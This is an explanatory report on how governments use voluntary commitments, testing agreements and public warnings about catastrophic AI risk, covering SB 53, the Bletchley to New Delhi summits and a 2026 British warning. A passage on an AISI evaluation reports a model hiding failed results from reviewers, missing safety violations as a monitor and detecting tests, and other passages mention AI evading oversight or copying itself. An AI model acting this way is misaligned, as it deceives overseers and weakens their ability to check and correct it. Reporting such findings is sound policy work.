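# Voluntary commitments and public acknowledgement of catastrophic risk as government tools for shaping AI

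## What governments can do about AI risk without passing a law

Governments can try to influence the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) without passing legislation. Presidents and ministers say publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, officials negotiate promises with the companies, and government institutes test new models with the developers' consent. Lawyers often call such measures soft law. They create no legal duties or penalties, unlike statutory regulation, in which a legislature sets duties and a public authority or a court enforces them.

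Most of these non-binding measures concern a small group of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks, whereas older systems did one. The best-known American frontier developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Legislators need a more precise definition, and one option is a threshold of computing power. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

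### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths, including human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The statute still lists familiar routes to harm. A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder or theft if a person did it. It might also escape the control of its developer or user.

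Some governments now take these possibilities seriously because the evidence for them has grown stronger, though more for some dangers than for others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the fullest review for policymakers, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminal groups and state-linked hackers already use AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

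There is less evidence for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities for it, but they also found that models could more often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous capability might go unnoticed before release. Their evidence stops in December 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, so their judgment about capabilities is less reassuring now.

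### From statements to statutes

The measures open to a government can be roughly ranked by strength. The weakest is an official statement, which acknowledges a danger but leaves everyone free to decide what to do about it. For example, after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, which warned, in a passage Bengio and colleagues quote, that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI".

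Agreed principles go a little further, since they describe how developers and users of AI ought to behave. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a set in 2019. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, lists these principles and a UNESCO recommendation among the soft law that international bodies already endorse.

In a voluntary commitment, named companies stake their reputations on a promise. Seven American companies made one to the White House in July 2023 (Federal Times, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards*, 2023), and six signed another in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Voluntary testing and reporting give officials information beyond the promise itself. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center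 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, both examine frontier models that developers have agreed to let them access.

A code tied to a law is optional at first but has legal consequences later. Under SB 53, for example, a state agency may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting, and a developer may then declare that it will follow that guidance instead of the state's own reporting rules. After that declaration, failing to meet the guidance breaks the law. The most binding tools are statutes themselves, such as SB 53, which carries civil penalties, and the European Union's AI Act, which carries fines.

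### Hard and soft law

The ladder is rough because a measure's strength depends on more than whether a court can enforce it. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) proposed three separate scales in *The Concept of Legalization*. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five authors, later used these scales to define hard and soft law.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule or promise legally binds the parties. Abbott and colleagues insist that a legal obligation differs in kind from a moral one, so a pledge labelled "morally binding", as in the CBS News headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, ranks lowest on obligation. Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, unlike "do not drive recklessly". Delegation is how far the parties have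 given someone else, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes about it.

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) follows Abbott and Snidal in defining hard law as binding duties that are precise, or that courts and regulators can make precise, with a third party to interpret them. An arrangement that is weaker in any of these respects is soft law. This definition of soft law is broader than everyday usage, since a treaty can be legally binding and still soft if its terms are so vague that each party may read them as it likes. The non-binding measures that governments use on AI are soft law with no legal obligation at all. Some legal scholars reject the idea that law can be harder or softer, arguing that a rule either binds or does not. Shaffer and Pollack grant that a judge must see it this way, but people who draft an agreement have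 many more than two options.

The scales can move independently, and some combinations work better than others. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is vague, but courts have spent more than a century working out what it means. Vagueness does more damage when no outside body has the authority to interpret the rule. Abbott and colleagues observe that in international affairs, the actors whose conduct an imprecise norm should govern are usually the ones who interpret it. Companies that promise "robust internal controls", a phrase Duball quotes from the 2026 pledge, have the same freedom unless someone else has the authority to define "robust".

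The Bletchley Declaration ranks low on legal obligation, precision and delegation to outside bodies. No state took on a legal duty by endorsing it. It names areas of concern, including misuse, control and cybersecurity, but doesn't specify what developers must do about them. Leaders at the summit gave outsiders one job, the scientific review that Bengio now chairs, but the review makes no policy recommendations and has no power to rule on anyone's conduct.

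SB 53 is a different sort of instrument. Obligation is high because a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Delegation is also fairly high, since a state agency reviews incident reports and may issue some regulations, and courts can interpret the text. Precision is mixed. The reporting deadlines are clear, with 15 days to report a critical safety incident and 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the statute is hardly more exact than a pledge about when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, because each company defines those thresholds for itself.

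A rough placing of the whole ladder on the three scales looks like this:

| Measure | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statement | None | Low | None, or fact-finding only |
| Agreed principles | None | Low | Low |
| Company pledge | None in law | Low to moderate | Low, unless outside auditors take part |
| Voluntary testing and reporting | None to take part | Depends on the agreement | Moderate: officials examine models but cannot order changes |
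| Code tied to a law | None until a company opts in, then high | Moderate to high | Comes from the law behind it |
| Statute with fines | High | Varies | High |

Voluntary testing lets an outside body assess a model independently, though no company has to take part. A law that relies on companies' own reports may never provide such an assessment.

The scales describe the form of a measure but not its effect. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could test whether harder law works better. In one of their examples, the softer rule works better. If drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual, a sign that reads "drive slowly" will slow them down more than a limit of 55. Shaffer and Pollack borrow a related distinction from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala between compliance,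 which means only that behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. An AI company that promises to do what it already does will comply perfectly, but the promise will have no effect on its behaviour.

### Why governments choose non-binding measures

Speed is the most obvious reason to act without passing a law. SB 53 took almost nine months to pass, from 7 January to 29 September 2025, while a pledge needs only the agreement of the people who sign it. Shaffer and Pollack list easier negotiation among the advantages of soft law. They note that parties bargain fiercely and at length over hard law because its binding terms will restrict them later.

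Uncertainty about the technology is another argument for voluntary agreements. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. A testing agreement is easy to revise, so it may let a government act early without locking anything in. Legislators can plan for revision too, which weakens this argument. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise every year on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit, although the legislature would have to act on the advice.

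A president or minister without a legislative majority can still issue a declaration or invite chief executives to a meeting. Abbott and colleagues note that states sometimes settle for precise but non-binding arrangements where legal duties would be politically infeasible. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a government cannot pass a law or does not want to. Duball reported that after the 2026 pledge the United States would "stick to a self-regulatory framework", which sounds like a chosen policy rather than a fallback.

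Governments also fear losing ground to rivals, since binding rules impose costs on domestic developers that foreign competitors may escape. This fear appears even in legislation. SB 53 opens with the finding that California leads the world in AI, and its later findings include a warning against burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Such fears can influence a government whether or not modest safety duties would make it lose its lead.

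Finally, a government has little legal reach over a company that trains its models in another country. Britain, for example, can regulate what foreign firms sell in its market, but it cannot send inspectors into a Californian laboratory without an invitation. There is no world regulator to do this instead. Wallach and colleagues expect serious difficulty in creating any inclusive international mechanism with enforcement powers, and the secrecy around proprietary technology makes it harder to design one that everyone would trust. Of the five components in the international framework they favour, only a body with limited powers to promote compliance with global standards needs a treaty. The others, such as a global observatory to inform policymakers, could start as soft law.

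Governments give up credibility when they rely on voluntary commitments. Shaffer and Pollack explain that a binding commitment is more believable because breaking it brings heavier legal and reputational penalties, and because it can come with bodies that monitor and enforce it. States therefore tend to prefer hard law where cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and harmful to others. Frontier AI seems to fit that description. Yet Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most efforts to manage its risks were still voluntary, which is hard to explain by the merits of voluntary measures alone.

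### Complement or substitute

Non-binding measures can complement regulation, by making it more likely or better, or substitute for it. Much of the dispute over voluntary AI commitments is about which of these they do.

Soft law can complement hard law by leading to it or by filling in the details of hard law that already exists, according to Shaffer and Pollack's account of the literature. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force when states adopted it in 1948, and binding covenants followed. Wallach and colleagues conclude from this that soft law lets states try out a commitment before they formalise it. Something similar happened with AI in California, where the legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. It then made the practice compulsory.

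A pledge can replace legislation by accident, if it makes a problem look solved and legislators turn to other things, or by design. Shaffer and Pollack's main complaint about earlier scholarship is that it overlooked how often states promote one instrument to undermine another, and a company or government that dislikes a coming statute has an obvious motive to offer a pledge first. But Abbott and Snidal wrote that soft law is often "preferable on its own terms", and if a pledge changed behaviour as much as a statute would, with less burden, the loss of the statute would matter little. A case against a pledge therefore has to show both that regulation did not follow and that the pledge achieved less than regulation would have.

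Commentators have already treated the 2026 White House pledge both as a substitute for binding rules and as a complement to them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the pledge as a good substitute that could lead to a standard of self-regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to turn the pledge into binding regulation, which would make it a complement. The effect of voluntary commitments may also differ between legislatures. California drew on voluntary safety frameworks to write a statute, but Congress could decide that those frameworks make a statute unnecessary.

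## What governments have said publicly about catastrophic AI risk

Leaders began to speak openly about catastrophic AI risk in 2023. The subject faded from summit declarations in 2025 and early 2026, then returned in Britain at the end of 2026. Some leaders have spoken of human extinction, and others of losing control of AI, which could lead to extinction but wouldn't necessarily do so. Others have mentioned only "risks", a word that also covers biased hiring software and faked videos.

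The main statements compare as follows:

| Statement | Date | Gravest danger mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Ursula von der Leyen, State of the Union speech | September 2023 | Human extinction |
| Rishi Sunak, Royal Society speech | October 2023 | Human extinction and loss of control |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Catastrophic harm and "issues of control" |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | AI that evades human oversight |
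| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024 | AI that tries to seize control from humans |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Risks in general |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Risks in general |
| Andy Burnham, evidence to Parliament | November 2026 | Loss of control |

### Extinction in official speeches

Politicians adopted the word "extinction" from scientists and company executives. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

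Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She gave no estimate of the risk herself, but called for a global panel on AI, modelled on the body that reviews climate science for governments. The European Union finished negotiating its AI Act three months later, but the speech can't have contributed much to that, since the Commission had proposed the law in 2021.

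Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, went further in a speech on 26 October 2023. He quoted the same sentence and added that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could "lose control of AI completely". But he told people not to lose sleep over it yet, and said Britain would not rush to regulate because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Instead he announced an institute to test new models, now called AISI.

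US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. The order's definition of those models included the ability to evade human control through deception. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice-President Kamala Harris said in London that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She also wanted governments to take present harms as seriously, suggesting that it is existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

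### The Bletchley Declaration

At Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, from the most capable models. The United States and China endorsed the text, as did Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The endorsing countries were particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

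The declaration's wording on loss of control is weaker than Sunak's. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which could describe anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can switch off. One early reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *the bletchley declaration on ai safety*, noted that the text did not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone. The commenter graded the wording "maybe B+" and was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries behind it. That breadth of support probably helps explain the weak wording, since the United States, China and Saudi Arabia are unlikely to all endorse a very specific statement.

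AISI was the most concrete result of this period. Its three core functions, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, were to test advanced systems, do basic safety research and help governments and others exchange information. The British government wanted the institute to be ready to assess the models due for release in 2024.

The EU's AI Act repeats the declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control and attributes the concern to "international approaches". The phrase appears in a recital, part of the preamble that explains the law's purpose. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts and regulators can use them to interpret the articles that do.

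Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more specific statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where companies also made safety commitments. The ministers recognised that models could pose severe risks if they could evade human oversight, by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. China did not join the statement.

### Paris and New Delhi

The names of the summits already showed the change of tone. Britain had hosted an AI Safety Summit, but France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later.

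About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, signed the Paris statement. It was mostly about jobs, competition, the environment and wider access to AI. The signatories commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul but did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. That same week, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias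 or free speech.

In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration on AI. In it, they called for secure and trustworthy AI and praised voluntary, industry-led measures, but did not acknowledge any catastrophic risk. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the meeting that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

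Politics is a more likely explanation for this retreat than weaker evidence, since Bengio and colleagues reported in the same month as the New Delhi summit that the evidence of danger had grown. By then the American government saw AI mainly as a race against China, and both host countries wanted investment and a larger share of the industry.

### China's statements on loss of control

Chinese policy documents have been more explicit about loss of control than the summit declarations. In October 2023 China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In September 2024 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists a future risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, published in September 2025, made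 preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

This is a remarkable concession for a government document. But the framework is guidance with no penalties, and a standards committee does not commit the Chinese leadership the way a speech by Xi Jinping would.

In November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not need to agree on how likely a general loss of control was. Their statement covered a single decision, which made it much more precise than the Bletchley Declaration, though it had no more legal force.

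### The British warning of November 2026

At his party's conference in autumn 2026, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain took over the G20 presidency in 2027. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the pressure on his government at the time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and AI agents built by American companies had carried out cyberattacks on public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

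The warning followed four days of events, starting on Friday 27 November, when attackers hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. Officials took some services offline. On Saturday Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. A letter from AISI arrived on Sunday. On Monday Burnham read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and his office published all four pages that afternoon.

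Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI published. They told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. In the passages recorded in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), they said it was "highly uncertain" how far this process would go and whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also called their main conclusion "highly uncertain", namely that AI might outrun people's ability to oversee it and cause significant harm.

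De Zoete and Burnikell were less tentative about the state of safety research. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" to make a model consistently do what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The uncertainty in their letter is mostly about how fast AI will improve.

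Alongside the letter, Faisal reports two figures on how much work AI already does inside the companies. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The figures measure different things, and neither directly measures how much faster research is going. A company could give a quarter of its work to AI and speed up only a little if the remaining work were the bottleneck.

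Faisal also describes AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is relevant because companies increasingly use AI to check other AI. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. It suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. This behavior makes the model a poor substitute for a human reviewer, though the evaluation does not show that it would try to escape control.

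The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains the mechanism more fully. AI agents already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If better AI does more of the research, it may produce better AI, which can then do still more. Developers would have less time to measure what each model can do and to test safeguards for it. Each generation would also shape the next one more, with fewer people involved. But according to the primer, there are also reasons progress could slow down rather than speed up.

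The letter's reason for warning the public now, despite this uncertainty, is that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was "already under way", as quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*. This is a version of the evidence dilemma, made harder because private companies hold much of the evidence. The letter's reasoning is a good argument for collecting information early, but a weaker one for any particular restriction, because it would apply equally well whether or not the acceleration was likely.

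### How Burnham described the danger

Burnham's language was stronger than AISI's, and it varied during the day. The most cautious version is in a Prime Minister's Office news release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which reports him as saying that the world "could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves few or no humans, and that this would be a tipping point. The same release later quotes him directly as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". An Associated Press story, ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), reports that he later told MPs, "We're at the tipping point".

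News coverage blurred the difference between what the prime minister said and what his advisers said. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the official transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment after the quotation from the letter ends. He may well have been right, and he had just spoken to two of the people best placed to know, but readers would have taken a politician's judgment for a technical finding.

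Burnham also told MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody or suggest that "all is doom". Extinction does not appear in his office's statement or in the passages he read out. Sunak had named extinction in 2023 but treated it as remote. Three years later, Burnham warned of the loss of human control, which is less final than extinction but which he treated as close, so his warning gives a government more reason to act soon than Sunak's did.

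Part of his evidence concerned a different danger, people misusing AI. He said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and that the speed and nature of the attack on the pensions department suggested that AI tools were used. These cases support his claim that the technology is changing quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

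### Four guardrails and a compact

Burnham proposed four principles, which he called guardrails, as the start of an international agreement:

- **Control.** People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to intervene.
- **Transparency.** Developers should be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and should report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts should check whether developers are managing the risks, and might work inside the laboratories to do it.
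- **AI for good.** Developers should build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

He wants the G20 to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, which Faisal dates to 14 and 15 December 2026. Until those proposals appear, the guardrails are imprecise. Almost everyone wants humans to always retain control, but the rule requiring it doesn't specify how much of its research a company may hand over to AI, or when it would have to stop.

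Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who had asked about loss of control, chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) twelve days earlier. Byrne told Burnham that the guardrails echoed the committee's report, and they do on transparency and independent checks. But *Guardrails for growth* also lists the lack of any statutory power to access models or halt their deployment, and weak rules on liability and whistleblowers. Burnham's four principles would not give a public authority the power to stop a company.

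Byrne then asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. According to the transcript Byrne posted online, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister answered that people in the laboratories had told him "intervention is needed" and were themselves becoming worried. His answer did not include a promise that inspectors would be let in.

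The larger difficulty is that the G20, whose members include the United States and China, normally works by consensus, so one determined government can block or dilute a text. Trump wrote on social media in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press. Burnham still tried to make a connection by describing guardrails to MPs as "President Trump's phrase". Trump's government seems unlikely to accept independent inspection of American companies because Britain proposes it, though his position could change before the summit.

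Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. AISI's letter suggests that the decisive developments could happen before then and become visible only afterwards.

### What Britain did at home

Burnham took some measures that did not depend on other countries. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI and will chair it himself, which should make it harder for departments to ignore the subject. He also offered AISI's expertise to other governments and to companies that want their models independently evaluated.

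The Budget had also provided £500 million, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. That money has to cover frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office gave one figure for all of these, so it is unclear how much will go to testing models. Even before this, AISI was much better funded than its American counterpart, which is allocated about $10 million a year according to the Associated Press, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. The Associated Press calls the American body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though it appears as CAISI in earlier documents.

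The binding part of the package is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government says it will pass. The bill toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends the rules to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help organisations withstand attacks made with AI, but it does not regulate how developers build or test their models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the bill could be used to introduce further requirements, and that Burnham acknowledged it does not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

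In November 2026, three years after Bletchley, Byrne's committee noted that Britain has no statute on frontier AI and that AISI is not a regulator. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto committed the party to binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in softer terms. But when asked about an AI bill on 30 November 2026, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter found no timetable for a bill.

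The government has given other reasons for waiting. At Labour's conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He therefore saw no point in a "bill for the sake of doing a bill".

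John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, said Narayan was overstating the position in English law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. A more basic weakness in the minister's argument is that firms in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so a British obstacle to training them would do little to protect British people from their effects.

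The best argument for Burnham's order of events is that recursive self-improvement would happen inside foreign laboratories, where British law has little reach. Still, domestic legislation and an international convention are compatible, and Byrne's committee recommended both. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for comprehensive AI legislation, and the government's reply on 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators.

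### Campaigns for acknowledgement

Some campaigners seek acknowledgement of catastrophic AI risk from individual legislators instead of waiting for ministers. ControlAI, a London-based non-profit, asks British parliamentarians to sign a short public statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It welcomes specialised AI for science and medicine but warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It also calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

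By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two Houses of Parliament had signed a statement that both names extinction as a risk and calls for a law, which makes it more demanding than anything agreed at the summits. However, signing is easy for a backbencher, and even easier for a member of the House of Lords, since neither has to draft the law or answer to the companies.

ControlAI's campaign has not yet achieved its central demand, as the government still had no AI bill at the start of December 2026. The campaign may have made the subject more respectable in Parliament, and two committees asked for legislation within a year. But the committees also knew about the cyberattacks and the departures from AI companies, so it is hard to say how much ControlAI contributed.

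A reasonable objection to centring such a campaign on extinction is that Parliament's time is limited, so a bill on superintelligence could displace one on harm that AI already causes. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm, and gives the examples of damage to mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to armed conflict. The trade-off is smaller for mandatory incident reporting, which would help with both, than for a ban on superintelligence, which would do nothing for people already harmed by chatbots.

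## How an official warning changes behaviour

An official warning does not require anyone to act, so it can only work by influencing what people choose to do. It may give them new information. It may also let rival companies see that they have all heard the same message, which matters if each would slow down only when the others did. Inside government, a warning may move the subject up the agenda and free staff and money for it. Leaders who have publicly called something a danger may also find it harder to defend doing nothing about it.

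The longest-running evidence on the effects of official warnings comes from smoking, aerosol sprays and climate change. AI developers differ from smokers and town councils in ways that weaken some of the comparisons, but the older cases include counts of what people did after the warnings.

### New information and the smoking campaign

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, published a report on the dangers of smoking. Warner (1977), in *The effects of the anti smoking campaign on cigarette consumption*, estimated the effect of this report and the publicity that followed. He fitted a model of cigarette demand to the years before the campaign, used it to project consumption without the campaign, and compared the projection with what Americans actually smoked. Major events such as the report cut annual consumption per person by 4 to 5%,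 but only briefly. Persistent publicity, supported by other public policies, had a much larger cumulative effect. Without it, Americans would probably have smoked 20 to 30% more in 1975 than they did.

Later research found a similar pattern. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews more than a dozen studies that estimated that consumption fell by about 3 to 8% in the year of a major event. Many of the researchers thought that consumption soon returned to its old level, though some believed that part of the fall was permanent. By then Warner had updated his own estimate, calculating that consumption in 1987 would have been 79% higher without the campaign. The figure rises to 89% if the campaign is also credited with changes in cigarette prices, since legislators may have raised tobacco taxes partly because of the health evidence.

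The "campaign" in these estimates includes not only official warnings but also the anti-smoking advertisements that American broadcasters carried from 1967 to 1970, the spread of rules against smoking in public places, and a gradual change in what people thought of smokers. The estimates also depend on how well a statistical model can describe a country where nobody learned that smoking kills. They are good evidence that years of publicity and policy together can change behaviour a great deal, but much weaker evidence about what the 1964 report did by itself. If warnings about AI work in a similar way, the effect of a single speech will fade, and the absence of such warnings from the Paris and New Delhi summit declarations matters more than it might seem.

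Vague warnings may have no effect. Congress required the first warning on American cigarette packets in 1965. According to a review, *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns*, the Federal Trade Commission reported two years later that the label had not affected consumption and that sales had risen in the first two months. Respondents to the commission's survey blamed the label's vagueness, and the commission recommended naming specific diseases such as cancer. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "issues of control" is similarly vague. *Tobacco*, a retrospective by the American public health group BMSG, describes early efforts to inform and persuade smokers as a partial success that public health workers regarded as a dismal failure. Many highly educated smokers quit, but overall consumption fell only modestly.

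If smokers believe a health warning, they can quit and protect their own lungs without anyone else acting. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can protect themselves from an AI catastrophe in a similar way. The companies' leaders have already heard about the danger, since several of them signed the 2023 extinction statement. A minister could tell them something new only by using information that no single company has, such as secret intelligence or test results from several competitors' models.

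Otherwise the information has to reach people with some influence over the developers, such as customers, investors, insurers, employees and legislators. They would need to believe it, and it would have to be specific enough to act on. An insurer can do little with a general warning that AI might escape human control, but it could raise a company's premiums after learning that the company's AI agents had broken out of a test environment.

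### Aerosol sprays and cheap substitutes

Aerosols resemble AI more closely than cigarettes do in one respect, because the danger was shared. In 1974 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina reported that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled many sprays, could damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. One person's choice of deodorant makes no noticeable difference to the ozone layer. Even so, the amount of these gases released by American aerosols fell 41% before the federal ban began, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

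The fall cannot all be credited to warnings. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, Johnson Wax, then the country's fifth-largest aerosol maker, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. That month Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays. The National Academy of Sciences confirmed the ozone theory in September 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway. A manufacturer that changed its propellant in 1977 might have been worried about the ozone layer, worried about its customers or preparing for the law, and two annual totals are not enough to separate these motives.

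The ban took effect in stages. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols in October 1978 and stop making the sprays that December, and shipments between states ended the following April. EPA's totals end in 1977, so they don't measure the further fall that the ban produced. They do show that before the ban, after three years of publicity and a growing threat of regulation, aerosols still released 59% of the 1973 amount.

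Switching was also unusually easy. Producers could use other gases or a mechanical pump, and EPA expected that consumers might not notice any difference. CPSC, the US consumer product safety regulator, reported an EPA estimate that consumers might save between $58 million and $240 million, although the industry could lose up to $267 million a year for four years. An AI company has no such substitute if the safer choice is to forgo a more capable model, because capability is most of what it sells. Cheaper precautions, such as an extra round of tests or a published safety framework, are more like changing a propellant. A warning alone is therefore more likely to persuade a developer to adopt these precautions than to pause.

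### Common knowledge

People have common knowledge of a fact when they all know it, they all know that the others know it, and so on. If a government briefs each AI company privately, none of them can be sure what its competitors have heard. A public statement removes that doubt, which could matter a great deal if each company would like to slow down but fears that the others would carry on.

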